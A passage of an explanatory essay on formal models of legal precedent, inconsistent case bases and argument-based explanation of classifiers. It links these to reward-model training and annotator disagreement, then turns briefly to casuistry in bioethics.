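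The result model is easy to extend to dimensions. A precedent binds a court if the new case is at least as favourable to the precedent's winner on every dimension, as in the comparisons between car searches. The reason model is harder to extend because, according to the *Introduction*, the ranking of reasons needs refining, although Horty's definition at first seems to carry over naturally.

The tax example shows the difficulty. Suppose a taxpayer spent 30 months abroad but kept a house at home. The court holds that the taxpayer's residence changed because the absence lasted at least 12 months. The next taxpayer also kept a house but was abroad for only 18 months. The court's reason still applies, so this taxpayer should apparently win too. But the tax authority can now argue that the absence lasted no more than 18 months. That was not true of the first taxpayer, so the first court never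 weighed it, and a decision for the authority on this ground would not contradict the precedent.

The authority could make the same argument about any absence shorter than 30 months. The precedent would then bind only when the new absence was at least 30 months, which is all the result model requires. The court's statement that 12 months is enough would have no effect.

Rigoni marks the point at which a scale switches from favouring one side to favouring the other. If absences of 12 months or more favour the taxpayer, an absence of 18 months cannot be a reason for the authority, and the precedent binds again. Prakken replies that it is often hard to say whether a particular value counts for or against an outcome. In Prakken's own model, the analyst specifies only the direction of each scale, for instance that a longer absence helps the taxpayer. This model can express less than Horty's and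 Rigoni's, but Prakken argues that it is easier to apply. It would probably be easier for annotators too, because people can agree that more padding makes a chatbot's reply worse without agreeing on where padding begins.

### What a label without a reason loses

In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) restate Horty's models in terms of classifiers, which assign an output to each combination of features. Their classifier can output a win for the plaintiff, a win for the defendant, or an open result. It must also respect the direction of each factor, so if it decides a case for the plaintiff, it must do the same in any case with at least the same factors for the plaintiff and no additional factors for the defendant. The researchers prove that a case base is consistent if and only if some classifier of this kind fits all its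 decisions.

In the result model, a precedent becomes an ordinary labelled example. In the reason model, the labelled example is a simpler case, which keeps all the factors that favoured the loser but only those winner's factors that are in the court's reason. In the trade-secret precedent, deception and security measures favoured the plaintiff, and disclosure favoured the defendant. The court's reason was the deception, so the example becomes a case with only deception and disclosure, labelled as a win for the plaintiff. A reason therefore gives the classifier the same information as a verdict on a hypothetical case.

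In the trade-secret example, three possible factors on each side give 64 combinations. A verdict alone settles one of them. It settles four if the direction of every factor is known, and eight if the court also gives deception as its reason. If the reason is missing, a developer could recover the other four by asking annotators to judge the simpler case, but would need some idea of their reason to know which factors to remove.

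The chatbot example shows what a reason would add. Suppose an annotator prefers a long correction to a short agreement because it corrects the mistake, and gives that as the reason. If correcting the mistake and being the longer reply are both factors in a reply's favour, the reason forces a preference for a correction over an agreement of the same length. This rules out the length model, which would score those two replies equally.

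But the reason does not force a preference for a short correction over a long agreement, because length favours the long agreement and the annotator has not weighed length against correction. A reward model that gave 1 point for correcting the mistake and 2 points for being longer would be consistent with the annotator's reason and still score the long agreement higher. To rule out such a model, the annotator would have to say that length should not count, or judge that pair directly.

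## Reasoning when precedents conflict

A court can use the reason model to keep its case base consistent only if the case base is consistent to begin with, and real case bases often aren't. American police may prolong a traffic stop if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a drug crime, and courts judge those grounds by all the circumstances together. Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray (2025), in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, studied 201 court opinions about such stops. In some cases, the court found enough suspicion when the only factor was that the vehicle's contents suggested drugs, but in others it found too little even though the police had that factor and more.

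Judges cannot take every earlier decision into account, so some conflicts between precedents are inevitable. Others arise because the factors do not capture differences in strength, such as the difference between a strong smell of marijuana and the presence of syringes. Morello and colleagues expect that dimensions would remove some of these inconsistencies.

### Two precedents that force opposite results

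Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, give a small example that uses four of CATO's trade-secret factors. With invented names, the cases are:

| Factor | Side it favours | *Adams* | *Baker* | *Clark* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defendant deceived the plaintiff | Plaintiff | No | Yes | Yes |
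| Product open to reverse engineering | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintiff told outsiders | Defendant | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Winner** | | Plaintiff | Defendant | Undecided |

The plaintiff in *Clark* has the same weaknesses as the plaintiff in *Adams*, who won, and can also complain of deception. *Clark* is therefore an a fortiori case for the plaintiff. But the defendant in *Clark* faces the same two factors as the defendant in *Baker*, who won, and can also point to the disclosure. So *Clark* is an a fortiori case for the defendant too.

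*Adams* and *Baker* conflicted before *Clark* arose, because the plaintiff in *Baker* lost with a stronger case than the one that won in *Adams*. In *When Precedents Clash*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) prove that any two precedents that force opposite results on a new case under the a fortiori rule also contradict each other.

Under the result model, both sides in *Clark* must win. Under the reason model, no new decision can undo the contradiction between *Adams* and *Baker*, so a court that applied the model anyway would have no permitted decision in any later case, even one with completely different facts.

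### Adding no new conflict

Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, works out a repair that Horty had suggested. A court need not keep the case base consistent, but it must not make it more inconsistent:

inc(Γ ∪ {c}) ⊆ inc(Γ)

Here Γ is the case base, c is the new decision, and inc(Γ) is the set of conflicts in Γ. A conflict is a pair of opposing reasons that some decisions rank one way and others rank the opposite way. If Γ has no conflicts, c may not create any, which is the constraint in the ordinary reason model.

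The winner in *Adams* had only one factor, so the court's reason must have been the security measures. In *Baker* it must have been reverse engineering. *Adams* ranks security measures above reverse engineering and disclosure, even combined. *Baker* ranks reverse engineering above security measures and deception, even combined. The court in *Clark* then has six possible decisions:

| Winner | Court's reason | Allowed? |
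|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | Security measures | Yes |
| Plaintiff | Security measures and deception | Yes |
| Plaintiff | Deception | No, because *Baker* ranks reverse engineering above it |
| Defendant | Reverse engineering | Yes |
| Defendant | Reverse engineering and disclosure | Yes |
| Defendant | Disclosure | No, because *Adams* ranks security measures above it |

The court may decide for either side, but it may not rely on deception alone or disclosure alone. No precedent supports those rankings, so each would create a new conflict.

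Contradictory precedents can still force a result. Suppose the defendant in *Clark* had also bribed an employee. *Baker* would no longer support the defendant, because the court in that case did not weigh a bribe. *Adams* would still count against every reason the defendant could offer, so the plaintiff would have to win. Canavotto calls *Adams* a "defeater" of a decision for the defendant and shows that a court may not make a decision that has a defeater but no supporting precedent. She also proves that at least one decision is always permitted, so precedents never require a court to decide for both sides.

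This test is practical. With CATO's factors and cases, looking for defeaters and supporters takes at most 296 checks, rather than 67 million, one for each pair of opposing reasons.

Where either side may win but every decision contradicts some precedent, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision with fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. This doesn't help in *Clark*, since each permitted decision has one defeater and one supporter. If there were a second precedent just like *Adams*, the method would favor the plaintiff. This is close to counting precedents as votes, with a local court's decision counting as much as one from the highest court in the country.

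### Court rank, date and overruling

When precedents conflict, common-law courts usually apply rules rather than counting the cases on each side. Di Florio and colleagues model these rules, using the civil courts of England and Wales as their example. The Supreme Court is at the top of that hierarchy, followed by the Court of Appeal, the High Court and the county courts.

A court starts with the relevant earlier decisions from courts that can bind it, which excludes the county courts. It then removes any overruled decisions. A higher court can overrule a lower one, and in this model the Supreme Court can also overrule itself. A decision is *per incuriam* ("through lack of care") if the court went against a binding precedent without the power to do so. The Court of Appeal may disregard its own *per incuriam* decisions, but a lower court must follow even those made by a higher court. Among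 the precedents that remain, the court follows the one from the highest court, or the most recent if that court issued several.

If *Adams* came before *Baker*, the answer in *Clark* depends on who decided them:

| Court in *Adams* (plaintiff won) | Court in *Baker* (defendant won) | Court hearing *Clark* | Winner | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | Court of Appeal | High Court | Plaintiff | *Adams* has the higher rank |
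| Court of Appeal | Supreme Court | High Court | Defendant | *Baker* overruled *Adams* |
| Court of Appeal | County court | High Court | Plaintiff | *Baker* binds nobody |
| Court of Appeal | Court of Appeal | High Court | Defendant | *Baker* is more recent |
| Court of Appeal | Court of Appeal | Court of Appeal | Plaintiff | The court may disregard its own mistake in *Baker* |

In the last two rows, the plaintiff could lose in the High Court and win on appeal even though both courts followed the rules correctly. This is because the High Court has to follow *Baker*, and only the Court of Appeal can correct it.

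A program has to trace a chain of decisions to find out which ones still count. For example, a later court may appear to overrule *Adams* but have ignored a binding precedent itself, so the overruling fails and *Adams* regains its force. A court also does nothing wrong by ignoring a precedent that another court has already overruled. An earlier model by Gabriel Broughton could not trace decisions this way, so once a lower court had defied a higher one, the precedents could no longer force a decision in any new case.

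Di Florio and colleagues prove that court rank and decision date always determine a single outcome if at least one binding precedent remains and no two decisions count as simultaneous. They allow for simultaneous decisions because a judge can't follow an opinion that another judge released the same week. Two such decisions from the same court can leave both outcomes open.

Their model also treats relevance as all or nothing, so a court cannot distinguish a relevant precedent. It does not represent the court's reason for a decision, but *Rule-based Classifier Models* (2025) adds this. The ranking still does not depend on how well a court reasoned. The main argument for preferring recent decisions is that political, economic or social change may have altered a court's view.

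### How much inconsistency real data contain

van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, measured how often data break the a fortiori rule. They count a case as consistent if no case with the opposite outcome forces a different result on it. One collection comes from Broward County, Florida, and concerns people whom a program called COMPAS had assessed for their risk of reoffending. The researchers looked at whether each person did reoffend within two years, given their age, sex, earlier offences, type of charge and time in jail or custody.

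| Data | Cases | Share consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, all features | 5,873 | 8.1% |
| Reoffending, age and earlier offences only | 1,342 | 4.2% |
| The same two features, with labels from a simple rule | 907 | 100% |
| University admissions | 500 | 80.2% or 91.2% |
| Customers leaving a telephone company | 7,010 | 59.2% or 95.6% |
| Dutch law on compensation for harm | 1,024 | 98.6% |
| Fictional welfare claims | 99,988 | 71.1% or 48.5% |

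A few unusual people account for most of the inconsistency in the reoffending data. One was a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who reoffended. Under the a fortiori rule, anyone younger with a worse record must then reoffend too, but 2,296 such people did not. Another was a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend, which conflicts with the many older people with better records who did.

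But these cases record whether people reoffended, which nobody decided, and as van Woerkom and colleagues point out, one person's behaviour sets no precedent for anyone else's. When the researchers replaced the outcomes with the verdicts of a simple rule about age and earlier offences, the conflicts disappeared. The 8.1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often judges or annotators contradict themselves.

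The measure also depends on the direction of each dimension. Where the table gives two figures, the researchers used two statistical methods to choose the directions. For the telephone company, the choice of method made a difference of 36 percentage points in consistency. The welfare claims look inconsistent under both methods, although a fixed rule produced every label. A fixed rule can produce labels that look inconsistent if a feature helps some applicants and hurts others, just as length improves some chatbot replies and worsens others.

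Missing features can also make precedents appear to conflict. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) tested the program's own risk scores and found only 0% to 14% of them consistent. The program seems to calculate its scores largely from weighted sums, which should obey the a fortiori rule, so the paper concludes that the public data probably lack important inputs, such as drug problems. Two defendants who look alike in the data may have differed considerably in the inputs the program used.

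The program also recommends a level of supervision based mainly on its risk scores, which the researchers had. The recommendations were 84% consistent with the raw scores and 100% consistent with the same scores sorted into ten bands. Sorting scores into bands should never raise consistency, because it can only make more cases comparable. This result led the researchers to an error in a much-studied dataset, which put a raw score of 0.14 in the seventh band and a lower score of 0.11 in the eighth.

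### Weighing precedents by their record

The traffic-stop opinions are a better test because judges decided them. Morello and colleagues repeatedly held back a fifth of the cases and predicted their outcomes from the rest. A strict method, which makes a prediction only when all applicable precedents agree, did so for 69% of the test cases. Methods that also handle conflicting precedents made predictions for up to 86%, which suggests that about 17% of cases had precedents on both sides.

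Their new method, the Log-Odds Precedent Aggregator, learns how far to trust each precedent. It counts how often courts reached the result that the precedent called for when it applied. It discards precedents that a stronger one makes redundant, then adds up the evidence for each side. Suppose courts reached the result that *Adams* called for in 9 of 10 cases, and did the same for *Baker* in 6 of 10. If plaintiffs win half of all cases, and we ignore the uncertainty in these rates, the plaintiff's chance in *Clark* is:

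σ(log(0.9/0.1) − log(0.6/0.4)) = σ(2.20 − 0.41) ≈ 0.86

If two more precedents like *Baker* applied and neither was redundant, the plaintiff's chance would fall to 0.73. A majority vote would favour the defendant by three to one.

To compare the methods on every test case, the researchers assigned the more common outcome to any case a method left unanswered. The methods scored similarly on a measure that gives both outcomes equal weight and has a maximum of 1: 0.754 for the new method, 0.751 for a simple majority of precedents, 0.740 for a standard machine-learning method and 0.733 for the strict method. The new method's advantage is that a reader can see which precedents it used, about 2.5 per decision, and how reliable each has been. But it predicts what a court will do rather than what the law requires, so a precedent that lower courts often ignore gets a low weight, even if it comes from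 the highest court.

### When annotators disagree

The usual reward-model loss goes further and pools everyone's votes into one set of scores. This has an advantage over precedent, because one odd label has little effect. The case of the 49-year-old woman would barely change a model fitted to all the reoffending data. Pooling works well when disagreement comes from carelessness or chance.

It works badly when groups of people want different things. Suppose 60% of annotators belong to a group that usually prefers a blunt reply, and the rest almost always prefer a gentle one:

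| Annotators | Share of votes for the blunt reply | Best-fitting lead for the blunt reply |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group (60%) | 85% | +1.73 |
| Smaller group (40%) | 5% | −2.94 |
| Everyone, pooled | 53% | +0.12 |

The pooled lead of 0.12 suggests that people hardly care which reply they get, when both groups have a clear preference.

Newer methods keep more of this information, so a system trained on examples doesn't have to average conflicting judgements. Some reward models predict a range of scores for each reply, which separates disputed replies from ones that everybody finds mediocre. Others learn separate scores for each annotator, or for groups of annotators who tend to agree. This requires the developer to record who made each judgement and collect several from each person, because a single unusual judgement could be either a minority view or a mistake.

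Separating the groups still doesn't determine which reply the chatbot should give. The pooled votes favour the blunt one. The average of the two groups' leads, weighted by size, is −0.14, which favours the gentle one. A rule that protects whichever group has more to lose would also favour the gentle reply, if the leads measure what people stand to lose. A lead shows how consistently a group chooses, not how much its members care, so it may not measure that.

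### Who would outrank whom

Courts can resolve conflicts by rank because the legal system settles in advance who has final authority. A developer could copy this quite easily by recording who made each judgement, when, and under which version of the guidelines. Before training, the developer could remove judgements that a senior reviewer had overruled or that followed guidelines no longer in force. If these judgements stay in the data, an ordinary reward model will average them with the newer ones.

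It is harder to decide whose judgments should outrank the others. The developer is the obvious candidate because it already writes the guidelines and chooses the reviewers. But a supreme court publishes its reasons and normally has no commercial interest in the result. An outside panel might be more impartial, but it would need authority from the developer or the law.

Expertise can justify ranking some annotators above others on some questions. A doctor should be able to overrule other annotators on whether a reply gives a dangerous dose, but nobody has similar authority on whether replies should be blunt or gentle. For questions like the second, Canavotto's approach may suit a value learner better than a hierarchy, because it can leave both answers open while ruling out reasons that would add to the conflict. But it would need the annotators' reasons as well as their votes.

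## Explaining a trained classifier by argument from its own cases

A system trained on labels can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, showed this with an invented welfare benefit that helps pensioners visit a husband or wife in hospital. He wrote the rules himself, so he knew exactly what a network trained on the cases ought to learn. To qualify, a claimant had to:

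1. be of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man)
2. have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years
3. be married to the patient
4. not be absent from the UK
5. have no more than £3,000 in capital
6. live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient was staying there, or further away if the patient was an out-patient

### Accurate networks that ignored two conditions

A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of them valid claims. It made each invalid claim fail a particular condition, with equal numbers for each of the six, and filled in the other values at random, so most invalid claims failed several conditions. Every case also included 52 irrelevant numbers. Bench-Capon trained three neural networks, with one, two and three hidden layers between input and output. On 2,000 new cases, they were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time.

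To test whether a network had learned the age condition, he gave it claimants who met the other five conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100. The two more accurate networks approved nearly everyone, including small children. The third responded to age, but its threshold was far too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of 5. Distance did not affect the decisions of any of the networks.

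The networks lost little accuracy by ignoring two conditions, because a claim that failed one condition usually failed another too. Suppose a network tests only the other four conditions, and a random value fails each condition half of the time. Of the 1,200 invalid claims, the network rejects the 800 designed to fail one of those four. Of the 400 designed to fail on age or distance, the first of the four conditions rules out 200 by chance, and the other three rule out 100, 50 and 25 of those left. The network wrongly accepts only the last 25, so it is right in about 99% of all 2,400 cases.

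On a test set in which every invalid claim failed exactly one condition, the networks' overall accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. Half of the claims in the set were valid, so a network that had fully learned the other four conditions would have scored 83%. These networks had therefore not fully learned those four either.

Bench-Capon then retrained the networks on a set in which each invalid claim failed only one condition. The largest network never got much above 80%, but the other two reached 98% on single-failure tests. They also learned the five-year gap between the ages for men and women, although they still set both ages about 15 years too low. But he had to know the conditions already to design this training set. Otherwise, he could not have told from the accuracy on ordinary cases that anything was wrong, since it was about 99% before and after retraining.

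### More data and better-chosen data

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and up to 50,000 training cases. These are their average results over 50 runs for the network with one hidden layer:

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
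| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Training on 2,400 well-chosen cases improved performance on the age and distance tests far more than training on 50,000 ordinary ones. The ordinary test barely exposes a failure to learn these two conditions, because a network that ignored both could still score about 99.8% on it, given the ranges from which Steging and colleagues drew their random values.

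It is uncertain whether real claims look more like the ordinary cases or the single-failure ones. Bench-Capon thought people mostly apply when they have some chance of qualifying, so real claims that are refused might tend to fail only one or two conditions. Steging and colleagues later called the ordinary cases more realistic because they involve less control over the data.

They also trained networks on a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for harm they have caused. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible cases. After training on 500 examples, which covered about 35% of these, a network with three hidden layers classified 98% of test cases correctly. But the law imposes a duty to pay only if the act can be imputed to the person, either because they were at fault or because law or common opinion makes them answerable. When only this condition was missing, the network usually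 predicted a duty to pay anyway. One table in the paper gives an error rate of 87.5% on these cases, while the accuracy in another implies about 68%.

Standard explanation tools only partly solve the problem. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output, to the welfare networks. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP gave little or no weight to the claimant's sex, the type of patient and the distance, which correctly suggested a fault. For the network trained on 50,000, SHAP ranked distance and type of patient as important, although the network scored only 64% on the distance test. A list of important facts can't show that a network is using the right facts in the wrong way, as this one was.

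Experts can also correct a learner by giving it reasons. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues describe an earlier project that tested argument-based machine learning on the same benefit. When the program misclassified a case, an expert explained the right answer, and the program had to take the explanation into account when it learned new rules. After six explanations, its rules were highly accurate, and their only flaw was a slightly wrong distance threshold. The expert still had to know the law, but did not have to design a training set around it.

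### A scheme for arguing from a precedent

HYPO and CATO argue from cases by procedures in their code. Researchers later wrote these procedures out as argument schemes, which are standard forms of argument with lists of questions that can defeat them. Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson gave an early version, and Prakken, Wyner and colleagues (2013), in *A formalisation of argumentation schemes for case-based reasoning in ASPIC+*, translated it into a formal logic of argument. Joining two of their schemes gives the main argument for a plaintiff:

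- The new case and the precedent share the plaintiff factors P and the defendant factors D.
- The plaintiff won the precedent, so P outweighs D.
- Therefore, the plaintiff should win the new case.

The possible attacks on it can be put as three critical questions:

1. Does the new case have a factor for the defendant that the precedent lacked?
2. Did the precedent have a factor for the plaintiff that the new case lacks?
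3. Did a defendant win another case in which P and D were both present?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the argument fails unless the plaintiff can downplay the difference. As in CATO, the plaintiff does this by citing a related factor that substitutes for a missing one or cancels an extra one.

Prakken and colleagues apply the scheme to Tony Mason's cocktail, with *Bryce* as the precedent. Bryce had demonstrated a method for designing information systems to a potential customer, which then produced a manual copying it. In both cases the plaintiff took security measures, the defendant knew the information was confidential, and the plaintiff disclosed it in negotiations. Bryce won, so the first two factors outweigh the third, and Mason should win too. The distillery has three attacks:

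| Attack | Mason's reply |
|---|---|
| Mason's recipe was open to reverse engineering, and Bryce's method was not | The drink was unique, which cancels this because both facts bear on whether others could get the information |
| The defendant in *Bryce* had agreed not to disclose the information | Mason's security measures substitute for the agreement, because both are efforts to keep the secret |
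| The products in *Bryce* were identical | None |

The second reply is weak, since Bryce had taken security measures as well as getting an agreement. But the formal model allows it, and the argument fails only because of the third attack. Prakken and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have left identical products out of their description of Mason's case because they were too obvious to mention. Desai and Ashley's list of factors includes them. With that list, the third difference disappears and Mason's argument succeeds, so the result depends on how the analysts describe the case. In the real lawsuit, the jury found for Mason but awarded him only one dollar.

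### Citing a training case to justify an output

Prakken and Ratsma, in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, treat a classifier's training examples as decided cases and use them to argue for its output. Their method needs the training data, the direction of each feature and the classifier's output for the case, but no access to its inner workings. The method starts from the output and looks for an argument that supports it, whereas HYPO's arguments leave the verdict open.

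The argument takes the form of a game. The proponent cites a training case that has the same outcome and shares at least one feature in favour of that outcome. The opponent can point to a relevant difference or cite a case that came out the other way, and the proponent then tries to answer. The output is justified if the proponent can leave the opponent without a reply, whatever the opponent tries. If a training case has no relevant differences from the new one, the opponent can't distinguish it and the output follows a fortiori.

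In a 2025 lecture, Prakken gave the example of a company that uses a classifier to predict which customers will leave. It predicts that John will stay. The proponent of this prediction cites Maria, a customer who stayed and, like John, had recently visited the company's website. The opponent replies that Maria had also downloaded software, which John had not, and that John had ignored the last mailing. The proponent answers that John downloaded a brochure, which shows interest just as downloading software does, and that he contacted the help desk, so he was still in touch despite ignoring the mailing.

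Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on three datasets and concluded that it may be feasible in practice. The main difficulties were that there were many possible explanations to choose from, and that explanations contained too many features and too little meaningful information. They say the method still needs to be tested with human users, and they don't know how well it suits classifiers in which one feature's effect depends on another.

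An experiment at the Dutch driving licence office suggests how often a decision would need this kind of defence. Prakken reports that a student, Joep Nouwens, took 15,843 decisions about people's fitness to drive, described by 123 dimensions, and used 80% of them as precedents for the rest. One version of the program predicted "fit" whenever the precedents did not settle a case, and was right in 70% of all cases. Another predicted "unfit" instead and was right in 64%. Exactly one version is right in each unsettled case, so if the precedents were always right when they did settle a case, they left about 66% of cases unsettled. If they were sometimes wrong, they left somewhat fewer. Many outputs would therefore depend on replies to differences, and such replies are easier to dispute than an a fortiori argument.

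### Disputes between whole cases

Prakken and Ratsma took the idea of an argument game from Čyras and colleagues' abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR), which treats whole cases as arguments. A default outcome applies when no facts are known. A past case attacks another if it has the opposite outcome and all of the other's facts plus at least one more. If several cases could make the same attack, only those with the fewest added facts do so. The new case removes any past case that has a fact the new case lacks.

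Suppose a benefits office pays claims by default. It refused *Evans*, who was abroad, but paid *Ford*, who was abroad on government service. A new claimant is also abroad on government service. *Evans* attacks the default, and *Ford* attacks *Evans*. Nothing attacks *Ford*, so *Ford* defeats *Evans* and the office pays the claim. If the new claimant were abroad on holiday, *Ford* would not apply, because it includes a fact the new case lacks. Nothing would then attack *Evans*, and the office would refuse the claim.

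In larger disputes, the program accepts every case with no attackers, rejects the cases they attack, and then accepts any case whose attackers have all been rejected. It repeats these steps until nothing changes. The chain of attacks and replies is also the explanation.

AA-CBR does not require specifying which side a fact favours (its direction), since the past outcomes show what each added fact changed. This helps when directions are unknown, but it gives up a fortiori reasoning. A fact that appears in no past case also has no effect, however serious. Prakken and Ratsma object that directions are often available, that many real features are not yes-or-no facts, and that Čyras and colleagues leave it rather unclear how the structure explains an outcome.

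*Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) tests a version of AA-CBR on 2,000 cases of Bench-Capon's welfare benefit. It measures accuracy, but a thorough check of the program's reasons is outside its scope. Invalid claims in these cases often fail several of the benefit's six conditions, so even a high score would not show that the program had found all six.

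### Explaining by issue

An argument can pass the formal tests and still make little legal sense. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, makes this criticism of Prakken and Ratsma's method, using one of their own examples. The cases are:

| | Precedent won by the plaintiff | Precedent won by the defendant | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the plaintiff | Deception, security measures | Bribery | Bribery, security measures |
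| For the defendant | Disclosure to outsiders, information available elsewhere | Disclosure to outsiders, information available elsewhere | Disclosure to outsiders, open to reverse engineering |

Suppose a classifier decides the new case for the plaintiff. The proponent cites the plaintiff's precedent, and the opponent points out that the new product can be reverse engineered. The method produces two replies. The first is that the precedent had a similar weakness, because the information in it was available elsewhere. The second is that the bribe cancels out the reverse engineering, although bribing an employee has nothing to do with how easy a product is to copy. The reader has to work out which reply is any good.

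Bench-Capon proposes dividing the argument into the legal issues that IBP uses. Nobody disputes that the defendant in the new case used improper means, so the explanation can leave out the difference between bribery and deception. Only facts about the information's value count on the issue of value, which rules out the reply about the bribe. The defendant's precedent doesn't work as a reply on the issue of secrecy, because the plaintiff in that case had taken no security measures.

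The explanation for *Boeing v. Sierracin* has just two points. First, Boeing disclosed its secrets to outsiders but restricted what they could do with them, and a precedent establishes that such restrictions are enough. Second, Boeing disclosed the information in negotiations, but Sierracin knew it was confidential, and another precedent resolves that conflict. A reader can ask "So?" to see what follows from a point, or "Why?" to see what supports it.

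Dividing cases into issues also reduces the number of precedents needed. In Bench-Capon's tree of issues, no point depends on more than five items, so at most 32 combinations need settling at each, compared with millions across whole cases. He estimates that fewer than 150 precedents would settle the whole tree. His estimate assumes that each factor is either present or absent, but the *Restatement of Torts*, which supplies the issues, covers matters of degree, including the extent of the security measures and how easily others could copy the information.

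Bench-Capon also looked at what the court wrote in Mason's case. The court held that the ease of copying the drink did not prevent the recipe from being a trade secret and had to be weighed with the other evidence. In that passage, the court did not mention that the drink was unique, which was Mason's reply to the same point in the argument scheme. The scheme had therefore produced a reasonable defence of the result, but a different one from the court's.

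### Does the argument show what the classifier computed?

The same gap affects explanations of classifiers, as Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge. Their method shows under what assumptions an output can be justified, but not how the classifier reached it. The welfare networks show how much this difference matters.

A network that ignores age can still correctly approve a claim from a woman of 70 who meets all six conditions. The method can then explain the approval by comparing her with a woman of 66 in the training data. Because the new claimant is even older, the age condition appears to have counted. The method would give the same explanation for a network that had learned the condition properly. As long as the directions of the features come from outside the classifier, the explanation depends only on the training data, the new case and the output, so it can't distinguish two classifiers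 that agree on that case.

The method is more useful when the network is wrong. If the network approves a woman of 40, the opponent can point out that every woman with a valid claim in the training data is 60 or over. The proponent has no good answer unless someone accepts that, say, the younger woman's lower savings make up for the difference in age. The failed justification is a warning that the output has no support in the training data.

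For the chatbot that corrects false beliefs, the warning would be less specific. The correction model and the length model would get the same explanation on every training pair, since the winning reply was always both a correction and the longer of the two. On the new pair, the models disagree, and each chooses a reply that lacks one of the two features all the precedents had. The developer would learn from the method that the training data does not settle the pair, but not which model to trust.

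The welfare benefit's distance condition causes a different problem. Living close to the hospital helps a claim if the patient is staying there and hurts it if the patient is an out-patient. Prakken and Ratsma's model cannot express this, because it assumes that whether a feature helps or hurts a claim does not depend on the other features. An analyst could split distance into two dimensions, one for each type of patient, but only if they already knew the condition.

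One defence of justification is that appeal courts work in a similar way, examining the reasons in a judgment without trying to discover what went on in the judge's mind. Someone refused a loan can also use a justification without knowing how the classifier works, because it names a comparable case and the differences they could dispute. But a judge is bound to some extent by the reasons given in earlier cases, while a classifier is not bound by an argument that another program wrote for it, so the argument is a poor guide to the classifier's later decisions. Similar doubts apply to the reasons that language models give for their own answers.

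Bench-Capon's tests of a good explanation, which he takes from a survey by Tim Miller, do not address this problem. They require an explanation to show why the other outcome was rejected, select what matters, avoid relying on probabilities and suit its audience. An explanation of the 70-year-old's claim could meet all four requirements and still describe a condition that the network never used.

One way to get closer to the computation is to let the argument make the decision. When AA-CBR classifies a case itself, the dispute between cases is the computation, so faithfulness is in question only if someone uses AA-CBR to explain a different classifier. Another way is to look for a smallest set of facts that guarantees the output whatever the other facts are. This is one of the logical explanations that Liu and colleagues apply to case-based reasoning. If a network's output did not depend on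 age, age would never appear in such a set. Finding a set by trying every combination of facts takes at most 1,024 queries for the Dutch law, but more than 10¹⁹ for a classifier with 64 yes-or-no features.

An easier check is to test the facts that the justification relies on. If it relies on the claimant being 70, a developer can change the age to 40, leave everything else alone and run the network again. If the network still approves the claim, the argument does not describe the network. This is Bench-Capon's 1993 test applied to a single claim. It also works on a reward model, where the developer could shorten the correction and see whether its score falls. The justification helps the developer choose which facts to change, but only from among the features that someone has already named.

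## Casuistry in bioethics and reasoning from paradigm cases

Courts publish decisions, usually with reasons, that later judges and computer programs can use. Most moral questions never reach a court, but people can still settle them by comparing cases. Casuistry does this by starting from paradigm cases, whose right answers people already agree on. Its revival in medical ethics owes much to a US government commission whose members agreed on what to recommend but not on why.

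### Eleven commissioners who agreed on cases

In the 1970s, Congress set up a National Commission to recommend when scientists could ethically use people in medical and psychological experiments. The hardest questions concerned vulnerable groups such as young children and prisoners. Five of the 11 commissioners were scientists, and the other six included lawyers and theologians. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked with them for several years, recalls in *Equity and Principles* (1982) that many onlookers expected the commissioners' opinions to clash, and that one predicted "matters of eternal principle decided by a six to five vote".

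The commissioners came close to agreement on almost every recommendation, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it in detail with clearer ones. When they were not unanimous, they knew what they disagreed about. Confusion began only when they asked which principles justified their conclusions, because the Catholics cited Catholic principles, the humanists cited humanist ones, and so on. Toulmin concluded that they were surer of their shared judgements, for example about the consent needed for research on five-year-olds, than of the principles they offered in support. He came to think that such principles connect a moral judgement to a person's religion or philosophy without giving it a firmer foundation.

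The Commission eventually published a set of principles in its Belmont Report. According to Arras's *Methods in Bioethics* (2017), the report became a major source for ethicists who start from principles, although the commissioners wrote it after they had agreed on the cases.

The episode is weaker evidence than it first appears because it is one participant's account of one committee. The commissioners also disagreed most when they turned to a different question. They never tried to derive their recommendations from principles, so nobody knows whether doing so would have led to less agreement.

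### A discredited method returns

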